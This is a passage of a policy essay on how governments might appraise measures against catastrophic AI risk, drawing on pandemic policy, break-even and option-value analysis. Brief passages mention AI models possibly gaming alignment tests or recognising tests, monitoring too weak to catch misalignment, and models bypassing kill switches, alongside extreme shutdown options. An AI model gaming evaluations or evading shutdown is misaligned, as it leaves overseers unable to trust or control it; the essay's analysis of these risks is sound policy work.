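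Some biologists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. This work, often called gain-of-function research, is the closest parallel to AI in pandemic policy because the researchers create some of the risk and some of the benefit, such as earlier warning of dangerous mutations.

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for studies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and the National Institutes of Health commissioned a risk-benefit assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The final report, published in 2016, was about a thousand pages long.

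Gryphon could estimate how much more dangerous an altered virus would be than the natural strain if both escaped, because epidemic models can compare two viruses with different transmissibility. It could not reliably estimate how often a virus would escape, because laboratories had too little data on human error. Gryphon treated deliberate misuse less precisely than accidents and described the benefits in words, without a money value. The government therefore had a comparison of some of the risks but no estimate of total risk to weigh against the benefits.

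The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on such research, used the assessment in its May 2016 report. The central finding, according to the board's *Teleconference Meeting Summary* (2017), was that studies expected to enhance a potential pandemic pathogen could benefit public health but also carry significant risks. The board recommended extra review before agencies funded such studies.

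In January 2017 the White House issued eight criteria for that review. Reviewers had to find, among other things, that the potential benefits justified the risks, that no safer method would answer the question equally well, and that the laboratory could do the work safely and respond to accidents. A department could end its funding pause by adopting a review process, and the health department did so that December.

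None of the criteria set a numerical limit on risk, so two panels could reach opposite decisions on the same proposal. The criterion on safer methods is the easiest to apply to AI, because a reviewer doesn't need to know the probability of catastrophe to ask whether a developer could get most of a new model's medical benefit from a narrower system.

The reviewers also depended on others to send them the right proposals. Reason (2025) reported that, under the system that followed, funding agencies such as the National Institutes of Health decided which experiments needed the tougher scrutiny. An agency that wants a project to go ahead has a reason to decide that the project does not need that scrutiny.

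### From review to prohibition

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had a new policy. The United States Government (2026) published that policy on 20 July 2026. It bars federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and could have significant negative consequences for society. A single independent body must review research that might meet this definition.

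The government has in effect decided the risk-benefit question in advance for the prohibited research, stating that such work should not go ahead "in any circumstance". It therefore does not have to estimate how often laboratory accidents happen. The benefits of an individual prohibited project also no longer matter, except where they affect whether the project falls within the definition.

The 2025 order has already delayed some benefits. Agencies had paused 40 projects under it, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. In the same article, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, says the new policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down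 some of this research would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

Researchers could respond to the policy by moving to work it does not restrict. Its funding ban does not cover privately funded work, although the government plans to consider further rules, and it does not prohibit purely computational research unless certain foreign organisations are involved. If a banned project moves to a private laboratory with weaker safeguards, the ban could increase the risk. Anyone appraising AI rules has to consider whether they could also increase risk, since companies might respond by moving abroad or no longer publishing.

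Scientists must also judge their own projects first and attest to the result in writing. The review body may audit up to 25% of the attestations that a project is not dangerous, and an institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for five years over a false one. If the body audited the full 25% at random, it would miss three out of four false attestations, so deterrence would depend mostly on the penalty.

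### What a year's delay would cost

The pathogen appraisal did not compare the value of lost research with the value of avoided risk. An appraiser can at least set up that comparison for AI. Suppose that delaying more capable AI by a year would lower each American's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Across 340 million people, that would save 340,000 lives on average. At $10 million per life, the value used in Jones's calculation, the reduction in risk would be worth $3.4 trillion.

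The cost of delay depends on what the AI would have done. Suppose it would gradually raise US output until it was 10% higher, and output would then stay 10% higher. A year's delay would lose the country one year of the full gain. US output is about $29 trillion a year, so the loss is $2.9 trillion. If the AI would also eventually prevent 10% of the roughly 3 million deaths in the United States each year, the delay results in 300,000 more deaths, a loss of $3 trillion at the same value per life. The total cost of $5.9 trillion exceeds the benefit.

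If the gains are 5% instead of 10%, the delay costs about $2.9 trillion and is worthwhile. The delay breaks even at a gain of 5.8%, but this threshold is proportional to the risk that the delay removes.

| Risk removed by a year's delay | Value | Delay is worthwhile if AI's eventual gain in output and in deaths prevented is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $0.34 trillion | 0.6% |
| 0.1 points | $3.4 trillion | 5.8% |
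| 1 point | $34 trillion | 58% |

Other assumptions matter less. Many of the deaths that medicine prevents would be among older people. If preventing each death adds ten years of life, while a catastrophe takes forty from the average victim, the medical gains are worth a quarter as much, and the break-even gain for a 0.1-point reduction rises from 5.8% to 9.3%. If AI permanently raised annual growth by one point, the lost output would be much larger, about $19 trillion at a discount rate 1.5 points above the new growth rate. A delay that removed a full point of risk would still be worth more than that.

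The result therefore depends on how much delay affects risk, and estimates of that effect vary far more than estimates of growth. In Gan's 75% scenario, a common rule that delays the end of the race by 12 months lowers the probability of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, to 47%. A sceptic who puts the entire risk at 0.01% cannot expect a delay to remove more than 0.01 percentage points. For them, a year's delay fails the test even if AI would eventually raise output and cut deaths by only 1%.

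The comparison also assumes that people go without all the benefits for a year. But developers can slow work on new models without withdrawing existing ones, and doctors and businesses have not yet found every use for those. In Gan's model, the common rule moves computing power from research to customers. An appraiser should count as lost only the gains that require the delayed models.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures the harm from delay in years of life. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, stopped ageing, those who survived its arrival might live another 1,400 years on average instead of 40. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

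This result depends on the assumption of a 1,400-year life. With 60 remaining years instead, the formula gives a limit of 33%. The formula also treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain to give the rest very long lives, and few voters would accept that bargain. Bostrom's later models, which count only people now alive, allow risk to fall as safety research advances. In these models, the best delay is usually between zero and several years.

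The effect of a pause also depends on when it happens. Bostrom suggests that developers should often move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result for its benchmark. A month's pause at the start of the takeoff period lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117, but a pause after month 15.9 increases it, because the existing model is already dangerous to keep running. Whether an earlier or later pause is better depends on whether developers can hold a powerful model safely while they study it, and on whether stronger models make safety research more productive, which would make later pauses more valuable.

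In the same analysis, an early month is worth more than twice as much (0.255) if companies move their research computing into safety work during the pause. A policy that only stops training may therefore provide less than half the benefit of one that also specifies how companies should use their computers in the meantime.

### Evidence that only the developer has

People in southern China began falling ill with SARS in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until February 2003. A government that reports an outbreak early helps other countries prepare, but they may respond by restricting travel and trade with it. AI developers have similar reasons to keep quiet, because a company that reports dangerous behaviour in its models risks regulation and lost customers.

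Outside reviewers have begun to examine some of this evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic completed a report on the risks of its own models. Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report's argument about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. In October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to conclude that catastrophic risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards or alignment training.

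The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. They relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither.

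A reassuring report should change an appraiser's estimate only slightly if its method might miss the danger. Suppose the appraiser starts with a 20% chance that a developer's models pose a high risk, and the developer's assessment would conclude "low risk" 95% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. That conclusion should lower the appraiser's estimate to about 14%. A better assessment that wrongly concluded "low risk" only 10% of the time would lower it to under 3%. These inputs are invented, but the example shows why the reviewers' doubts about the methods matter as much as their agreement with the conclusion.

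METR had much wider access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, since publishing research methods could speed up the race between developers. However, the redactions mean that a government cannot check METR's conclusions unless it obtains the evidence confidentially.

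The comparison with outbreaks has limits, because an epidemic may be harder to hide than an unreleased AI model. Sick travellers and crowded hospitals eventually reveal an epidemic, whatever a government reports. Countries revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, partly in response to SARS, so that the World Health Organization could act on information from sources other than governments. An unreleased model may leave no trace outside the company that built it, apart from what employees disclose.

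The developer may also not know how risky its AI system is. China's officials could count patients, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Even full access to a company's files would not provide the missing measurement.

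### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Developers also set many of the thresholds they judge their models against. Anthropic changed two of its thresholds, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and listed the changes in its *Risk Report* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but an appraiser should record both the original and the revised versions. Otherwise, the same level of danger can move from above the threshold to below it unnoticed.

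The thresholds are not comparable between companies or with the law. In its safety framework of April 2025, OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, but promised to keep them more protective than the rival's. That clause may be sensible for a single company, but if every company had one, the least careful developer could lower the standards of all the others. An appraiser should therefore not treat such safeguards as fixed.

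*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that democratic institutions should make these choices. It draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis and thought experts should measure risks and leave society to decide which to accept. Starr proposed that nuclear power should not expose anyone to a yearly risk of death above about one in 10,000.

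The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament fall on opposite sides of that limit, so applying it to AI does not settle the matter. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly chance of about 0.23% between 2030 and 2050 that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, so an average person's yearly risk of being killed is at least 2.3 in 10,000. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a risk of at least 0.36 in 10,000, which exceeds Starr's limit only if a typical catastrophe would kill more than about 28% of people. With a public threshold, developers would at least know what they have to show.

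### Whether self-interest is enough

A developer has good reasons to prevent a catastrophe, since its owners would lose the company and its staff might die. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%. Someone who believes that is unlikely to ignore safety.

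Smaller failures matter to companies too. Customers avoid unreliable products, and several developers paused some training after security incidents in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which firms compete on safety. Amodei had come to think this was no longer enough and that developers also had to slow the growth of capabilities.

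Liability law can strengthen these incentives for accidents that a company can afford to pay for, but it is much weaker for catastrophes. If an AI system has a 1% chance of killing all 340 million Americans, the expected loss is $34 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $10 billion, about a three-thousandth of the total. After such a catastrophe, there might be no court left to award damages. A government could require insurance, but insurers also can't pay out more than they are worth.

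Competition weakens the remaining incentives. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated.

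The dilemma is weaker in Gan's model, where one company's restraint reduces the risk somewhat. When one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is a large gain, but only 27% of what the company would achieve if the same rule bound all three. The restrained company also gives up much of its chance of winning, so Gan expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail.

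International rivalry raises similar doubts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, since a country gains nothing from winning a race to build something it cannot control. It also cites an opposing argument from a think tank, the American Enterprise Institute, that a moratorium by the United States alone would give China a large advantage. Which view is right depends heavily on whether governments believe the danger is real and can check that their rivals have stopped.

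Self-interest probably reduces the risk from AI, especially the risk of failures that would hurt the responsible company first. It is less reliable for a catastrophe, where the company that takes the risk keeps most of the reward and bears little of the loss. A baseline should therefore give the September pledges only partial credit. In the earlier example, a law removed 0.5 points of risk if companies did nothing on their own and 0.1 points if they kept their pledges. An appraiser who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the pledges will be kept would credit the law with 0.4 points.

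## Comparing the measures a government could buy

In 2017, British officials planning a stockpile of protective equipment for an influenza pandemic rejected eye protection for most health and care staff because it failed a cost-benefit test. Less than three years later, doctors and nurses were protesting about equipment shortages. A method for comparing AI measures should be able to show whether the 2017 decision was a mistake.

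### How eye protection failed its appraisal

The recommendation came from a sub-committee of NERVTAG, the scientific group that advises the UK government on new respiratory viruses. The health department was due to start replacing its stockpile in spring 2016 and wanted to know what to hold. NERVTAG recommended a visor or safety glasses for all hospital, community, ambulance and social care staff in close contact with pandemic patients. The sub-committee called the evidence on masks "thin", but cited some evidence that the virus could infect people through the eyes. It also wanted staff to trust the advice enough to come to work.

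*Coronavirus* (Merrick, 2020), which draws on minutes obtained by the Guardian, reports that officials at a meeting in June 2017 were told that eye protection would raise the cost of protective equipment four- to six-fold, with "a very low likelihood of cost-benefit". Minutes of the Department of Health's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Programme Board* (2017) record that the sub-committee reviewed its recommendation after analysts advised that it would not be cost-effective. By September, its new advice was that staff did not routinely need eye protection, but that the department should buy enough for procedures that spray fine droplets into the air and for occasions when body fluids were likely to reach a worker's face.

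The minutes contain no new evidence about infection through the eyes. So a judgement about cost had changed what looked like clinical advice, and a minister who read only the revised version could not have known that the scientists had first recommended something else. A spokesperson for Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, told Merrick that Hunt did not believe he had been personally involved in decisions about protective equipment. For AI, too, technical advisers should state what they think would work, and officials should separately record what they decided not to pay for.

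The department defended the decision in 2020, saying that cost-effectiveness, shelf life and storage were proper considerations and that the evidence did not support a vast increase in spending on masks with built-in visors. But the sub-committee had only mildly preferred built-in visors and had accepted safety glasses as an alternative.

### Whether the sum or the threshold was wrong

The September minutes record the analysts' conclusion but not the calculation, so readers can only work out what the answer would have depended on. Suppose eye protection added £200 million to the cost of a stockpile that lasts ten years. At the 3% yearly probability that officials used, the chance of a pandemic within ten years is about 26%. In 2017 the health service normally paid up to about £30,000 for a treatment that gave a patient one more healthy year. At that threshold, eye protection would have to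 save about 25,000 healthy years in a pandemic to justify its cost, which is equivalent to saving the lives of roughly 850 staff with 30 healthy years ahead of them.

In the British worst case, a pandemic kills 750,000 people. If health and care staff faced the same risk as everyone else, about 34,000 of the 3 million would die, and eye protection would need to prevent one in 40 of those deaths to pass the test. In a pandemic that killed 40,000 people, about 1,800 staff would die, and it would need to prevent nearly half of those deaths. Doubling the threshold to £60,000 would halve the number of lives it must save, while assuming the severe pandemic instead of the mild one cuts the share of staff deaths it must prevent by a factor of about 19. A routine health threshold might have been too strict for a rare disaster, but the assumed severity probably mattered more.

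The result also depends on which effects the analysts counted. Infected staff pass the virus to patients, and sick or frightened staff leave wards understaffed. A calculation that included only the health of the person wearing the glasses would omit both effects.

The analysts also had to choose what to compare the stockpile with. If a government would otherwise buy eye protection once a pandemic began, the alternative is buying late at crisis prices. With a 26% chance of needing the equipment, buying in advance is cheaper on average if the emergency price is more than about four times the normal one, before discounting. The British government did buy late. By 28 March 2020 it had delivered 1.9 million sets of eye protection to the front line, and the British Medical Association said GPs were still at risk. Glennerster and colleagues compared building vaccine factories early with building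 them late for the same reason.

Even a correct calculation for influenza would have covered only one disease. NERVTAG also considered MERS and thought that staff would need respirators, which protect better than surgical masks, for all clinical contact with patients. It advised against a separate stockpile because MERS did not seem able to cause a pandemic, and it expected staff to use the influenza supplies if necessary. Nobody appraised a stockpile for a coronavirus that was less deadly than MERS but spread far more easily.

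The department did not apply the same test to every measure, either. At the September meeting, the board agreed that keeping an old stock of bird flu vaccine was a viable option, although NERVTAG had originally recommended disposing of it and the deputy chief medical officer said the costs were not clear. It asked for cost-effectiveness work afterwards. The decision may have been sensible, but it shows how much can depend on whether analysts calculate a measure's cost before or after officials come to favour it.

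### Stopping the spread, and the harm done by the response

The same minutes list five areas of work on pandemic influenza across government: hospital surge and triage, community and social care, excess deaths, the resilience of other sectors, and ethical, legal and communications questions. A survey of local authorities had found that they lacked plans for temporary mortuaries. None of the five areas aimed to slow transmission. The health department was working separately on vaccines and antiviral drugs, but in the previous pandemic the vaccine had taken three to four months to arrive.

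Hallett concluded that the government's 2011 strategy had not adequately considered prevention, whether a response would be proportionate, or what economic and social harm it might do. Planners had prepared to treat the sick and bury the dead. Hallett called the legal order to stay at home, announced on 23 March 2020, "hitherto unimaginable". Nobody had appraised such an order because nobody had planned for one. Children lost schooling, domestic violence increased, and millions of patients did not seek or did not receive treatment for other illnesses.

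These two failures probably made each other worse. A government that cannot trace and isolate early cases has fewer alternatives to restricting everyone, so neglecting prevention increased the cost of the response.

A government could make the first mistake with AI by paying for incident response, the more familiar purchase, and neglecting prevention. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the harm from critical AI failures. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends sharing good practice in real-time incident response with other countries, including adversaries. Such measures would help with any incident that people can contain, but in an unrecoverable catastrophe they are useful only while somebody can still stop the system. Preventive measures,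 such as securing models against theft, research on making them safe and limits on dangerous training runs, act earlier.

The case for spending on response as well is that prevention will sometimes fail. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with tightly linked parts, however good the safety devices. Companies are now putting AI agents into such systems. Jackson expects frequent accidents and argues that countries able to absorb them with little damage could gain more from AI than countries that develop it first. This is a good argument for backups and recovery plans, but it concerns incidents much smaller than a national catastrophe, so it is little help in deciding how to divide money between preventing an extinction-level event and responding to one.

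The second mistake would be to leave out the harm done by an emergency shutdown. Vermeer, a researcher at the policy research organisation RAND, assessed some extreme ways of stopping a rogue AI system. One was to detonate a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would damage electronics. Its effect on the AI system is highly uncertain, and the damage to infrastructure and the risk of nuclear escalation make it unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances. Another was to shut down the internet, which would be very difficult technically and logistically. DW's coverage of an American proposal for a less drastic AI kill switch mentioned the concern that models might become sophisticated enough to bypass one.

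An appraiser can roughly estimate the cost of false alarms. The United States produces about $80 billion of output a day, so a shutdown that halved output for a week would cost about $280 billion, without counting deaths in hospitals that lost their networks. One false alarm every 20 years would cost an average of $14 billion a year, which may well exceed the cost of the switch. Officials who knew this might also hesitate in a real emergency, so the appraiser should lower the switch's expected effectiveness. A switch that disconnects one data centre does much less damage and is easier to use.

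### Break-even analysis

Nobody knows how much most AI measures would reduce the risk. A government can instead use break-even analysis to calculate how large the reduction must be to justify the cost. If a programme costs *C* and the disaster would cost *L*, the programme pays for itself when it lowers the probability of the disaster by at least *C*/*L*. For a $10 billion programme, the required reduction is therefore much smaller for a disaster that would cost far more.

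| Disaster | Loss | Required cut in its probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident at the Delphi study's financial threshold for catastrophe | $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| Average influenza pandemic in the Council's 2019 study | $1.81 trillion | 0.55 points |
| COVID-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | 0.06 points |
| Death of every American | $3.4 quadrillion | 0.0003 points |

The last loss is 340 million lives valued at $10 million each, and the required cut in the probability of catastrophe is about 3 in a million. Someone who puts that probability at 1% need only believe that the programme would reduce it by 1/3,400 of its value.

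The test is informative in the first row, where a programme must cut the chance of a $100 billion incident by ten points. Showing that takes strong evidence, and many proposals would fail. Almost any proposal passes in the last row. Alignment research, bunkers and a poster campaign could each plausibly prevent 3 catastrophes in a million, and nobody could measure a change that small, so an appraiser can't use the test to choose between them.

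With a threshold this low, the possibility that a programme does harm also matters. Some safety research helps developers build more capable systems sooner. If that added 10 in a million to the risk, the programme would have to remove about 13 in a million to break even, over four times as much as before. When a measure is cheap and the potential loss is enormous, it is often harder to tell whether the measure reduces risk on balance than whether the reduction would be large enough to justify the cost.

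The analysis is more useful if the appraiser divides the required effect into steps. At a risk of 1%, a research programme would break even if it had a 10% chance of producing a method that works, developers had a 10% chance of adopting the method, and the method would then prevent about 3% of catastrophes. Researchers can test whether a method reduces bad behaviour in existing models, and officials can ask developers whether they would use it and what it would cost them. The last step is the hardest to estimate, because a method that works on today's models may fail on a more capable one that can recognise a test. The Council of Economic Advisers could base its vaccine calculation on how well a vaccine had worked in 2009. There is no comparable evidence for AI measures, so Jones made even the case for spending 5% of GDP conditional on how effective the spending would be.

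In October 2025, RAND published a report that applies this reasoning to AI, examining what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. Jackson describes related work with David Frelinger from the same year, which used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to construct AI scenarios costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. Break-even analysis suits scenarios of that size because the required reductions are large enough to dispute. An appraiser could start with these scenarios and treat protection against extinction as an additional benefit, since a measure that breaks even on smaller incidents does not depend on the $3.4 quadrillion.

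### Measures that may never become law

A measure also has to be adopted before it can reduce risk. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study that RAND ran in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, 24 American experts in AI technology and policy judged how desirable and feasible 11 kinds of legal and policy measure were.

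The experts were not optimistic about most of the measures, and by the end they had become more sceptical about feasibility. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors came out worst. The experts also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, so Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on measures that do not need the federal government, including legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

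Events since then partly support that forecast. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026 and a New York law takes effect in January 2027, while the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. But the panel was small and entirely American, and its answers are nearly two years old.

An appraiser can use such judgements to discount a measure's benefit, but should not use them to exclude the measure. Suppose a voluntary standard would remove 0.01 points of risk and has an 80% chance of adoption, while a mandatory one would remove 0.1 points and has a 10% chance. The expected reductions are 0.008 and 0.01 points, so the mandatory standard is worth slightly more even though it probably won't be adopted. Drafting it in advance would cost little compared with enforcing it. Feasibility can change quickly in an emergency, as the stay-at-home order showed, and a government that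 has prepared only the popular measures may then have to improvise the others.

### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues propose capability-based planning, a method from defence that requires neither a probability of catastrophe nor a money value for it. The method starts from what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. The British government already does something similar for emergencies in general, and in 2026 it assessed 23 national response capabilities.

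The first step is to collect scenarios. For each of four kinds of crisis, Mengesha and colleagues chose three yes-or-no characteristics and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the characteristics were whether access to the AI was concentrated, whether the harm was tangible and whether the AI had improved itself. This method is meant to keep one type of scenario from dominating the set. When the United States built a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards it.

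Each capability is defined as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system's computing power. For each scenario, a rater decides whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without specific preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and the harm it does to others, each on a three-point scale. A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its aims.

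| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | it helps and does not cause severe harm |
| Decisive only | it changes the course of the crisis and does not cause severe harm |
| Do no harm | it helps and costs the government only money and effort |
| No substitute | it helps and the response fails without it |
| Worst case | it meets the previous rule in an existential scenario |

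Raters score side effects separately, so an internet shutdown cannot score well on "do no harm" just because it would work. British pandemic planners had no separate score for the side effects of a lockdown.

In their small pilot of 13 capabilities, Mengesha and colleagues found that mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. They take this as a sign that governments could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept. They give too little attention to the exception, the "decisive only" rule, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, more than any other capability. Coordination seldom ends a crisis, even though it helps in almost all of them. In 2019 the UK had many committees but no way to trace infections on a large scale, and a government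 that bought only the "no regret" capabilities for AI could end up in a similar position.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time. At 99% each, the figure is 89%. An appraiser who assessed these capabilities one at a time might reject every one, because any eleven achieve little without the twelfth. The appraiser should price them as a set. If the set is too expensive or too unreliable, that is a reason to spend the money on prevention.

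The method does not consider price. Eye protection might well have passed the "no regret" rule, since it has few side effects and a government cannot easily find millions of visors when every other country wants them, but a rater would not have seen the four- to six-fold increase in cost. The method also makes implicit assumptions about probability. Counting every scenario equally gives a remote one the same influence as a likely one, and adding another cyberattack scenario raises the ranking of any measure that stops cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of scenarios acts as a hidden set of weights.

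### Precaution and expected value

Under the precautionary principle, states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when delay could have irreversible consequences. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI's extinction risk. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content.

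The precautionary principle corrects the error of treating weak evidence of danger as evidence of safety. An official following it would not have been reassured by the estimate of 200 deaths from a new coronavirus. But the principle sets no limit on spending and gives no way to choose between measures. Someone applying it in 2017 would have bought the eye protection, and could as easily have bought respirators for all staff. The sub-committee rejected those because the evidence did not fully support them and fitting them would have been extremely difficult. Precaution can also be a reason both for and against the same measure, since an internet shutdown or a long delay to medical AI could kill people, and those deaths are irreversible too.

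Expected value handles such conflicts better because the appraiser multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and can therefore weigh the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a missed catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley use it to argue for much more spending on catastrophic risks, without any special rule for them. Its main weakness for AI is its inputs, especially the estimates of how effective each measure would be. If those estimates are invented, the resulting ranking looks more exact than one based on a three-point scale but contains no more information.

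These methods work best in sequence. Planning by capability is good for finding what is missing, such as an agency with the power to order a cloud company to shut down a model. Break-even analysis can then show how effective each purchase, or set of purchases, would have to be, and expected value can rank those for which evidence exists. Precaution is most useful for the remaining measures, where the danger is serious and nobody has yet gathered the evidence. A government can pay for a trial or an exercise of these measures before it commits to the full programme. Some steps would cost so little that they hardly need an appraisal, such as naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis in advance, which Mengesha and colleagues recommend.

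## Deciding when to act if no warning comes

After comparing its options, a government still has to decide when to fund them. Officials often prefer to wait for a warning event, because a programme funded today may turn out to be unnecessary. The case for waiting depends on whether the warning will come early enough to act on, and on how much of the harm people could still undo if it doesn't.

### What waiting is worth

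Suppose there are two periods. In the first, a government can buy a safety programme for $20 billion or wait. In the second, there is a 10% chance that AI proves dangerous, in which case it does $300 billion of damage unless the programme is in place. Buying now looks better than never buying, because the programme costs $20 billion and the expected damage without it is $30 billion.

Now suppose that a warning at the end of the first period will reveal whether AI is dangerous, while there is still time to buy. A government that waits pays the $20 billion only in the dangerous case, which comes to $2 billion on average. Waiting therefore saves $18 billion on average, which economists call the option value of waiting.

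Real warnings are less reliable. Let *w* be the chance that a usable warning comes if AI is in fact dangerous. The average cost of waiting, in billions, is then

0.1 × [20*w* + 300(1 − *w*)] = 30 − 28*w*.

This equals the $20 billion cost of buying now when *w* is about 36%. The required reliability depends heavily on the size of the loss and on how much of it people can prevent by acting late.

| Loss if AI is dangerous | Average cost of waiting if no warning comes | Waiting is better if *w* is above |
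|---|---|---|
| $300 billion, half of it avoidable by buying late | $17 billion | 0% |
| $300 billion, none avoidable | $30 billion | 36% |
| $3 trillion, none avoidable | $300 billion | 94% |
| $30 trillion, none avoidable | $3 trillion | 99.4% |

In the first row, waiting is the better choice even if no warning ever comes, because the government can still buy the programme after the damage begins. Pandemics are partly like this, since Glennerster and colleagues found that vaccine factories begun during a pandemic are worth just under a third as much as factories built beforehand. The last row describes a loss of about one year's American output. Even at that loss, which is far smaller than the loss from extinction, almost no real warning system would be reliable enough to justify waiting.

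The spending is irreversible too, which is the main argument for waiting. If the government could resell an unneeded programme for half its price, buying now would cost only $11 billion on average, and in the second row a warning would have to be 68% reliable to justify waiting. An appraiser should therefore ask whether a measure has other uses, as a vaccine factory does between pandemics.

For *w* to be high, a smaller event must happen first, people must recognise what caused it, the government must decide to act, and it must finish in time. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before, *w* is only 41%. That is just high enough to justify waiting in the second row, but far too low in the third.

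### Two warnings before COVID-19

South Korea had a useful warning in May 2015, when a traveller returned from the Middle East with MERS. The virus infected 186 people, nearly all of them in hospitals, and killed 38. The government made the outbreak worse by refusing for more than two weeks to say which hospitals had cases.

Afterwards, parliament changed the law to let investigators obtain patients' phone location and card payment records, and to require officials to tell the public where patients had been. Regulators gained an emergency procedure for approving diagnostic tests. In December 2019 health officials rehearsed an outbreak in which a family came back from China with an unknown pneumonia. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four confirmed COVID-19 cases, officials asked companies to make tests, and regulators approved the first one eight days later.

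South Korea recorded about 900 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, and the UK more than 70,000, or roughly 60 times as many per head. South Korea's reforms after MERS were meant to speed up testing and tracing, and the country did both quickly. The reforms cannot explain the whole difference, because South Koreans were already used to wearing masks, and New Zealand also kept deaths very low without having had a MERS outbreak.

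The influenza pandemic of 2009 had nearly the opposite effect in several countries. In July, British planners allowed for up to 65,000 deaths, but the virus killed fewer than 500 people in Britain. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated about 6 million people. The most visible mistake was therefore overspending. The United States handed out much of its national stock of respirators and had not fully replaced them by 2020.

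Hine reviewed Britain's response and judged it proportionate and effective, which was fair for so mild a virus. Officials had given up tracing contacts in July 2009, though, because there were too many cases. This was a warning about capacity, but it had little effect because so few people died.

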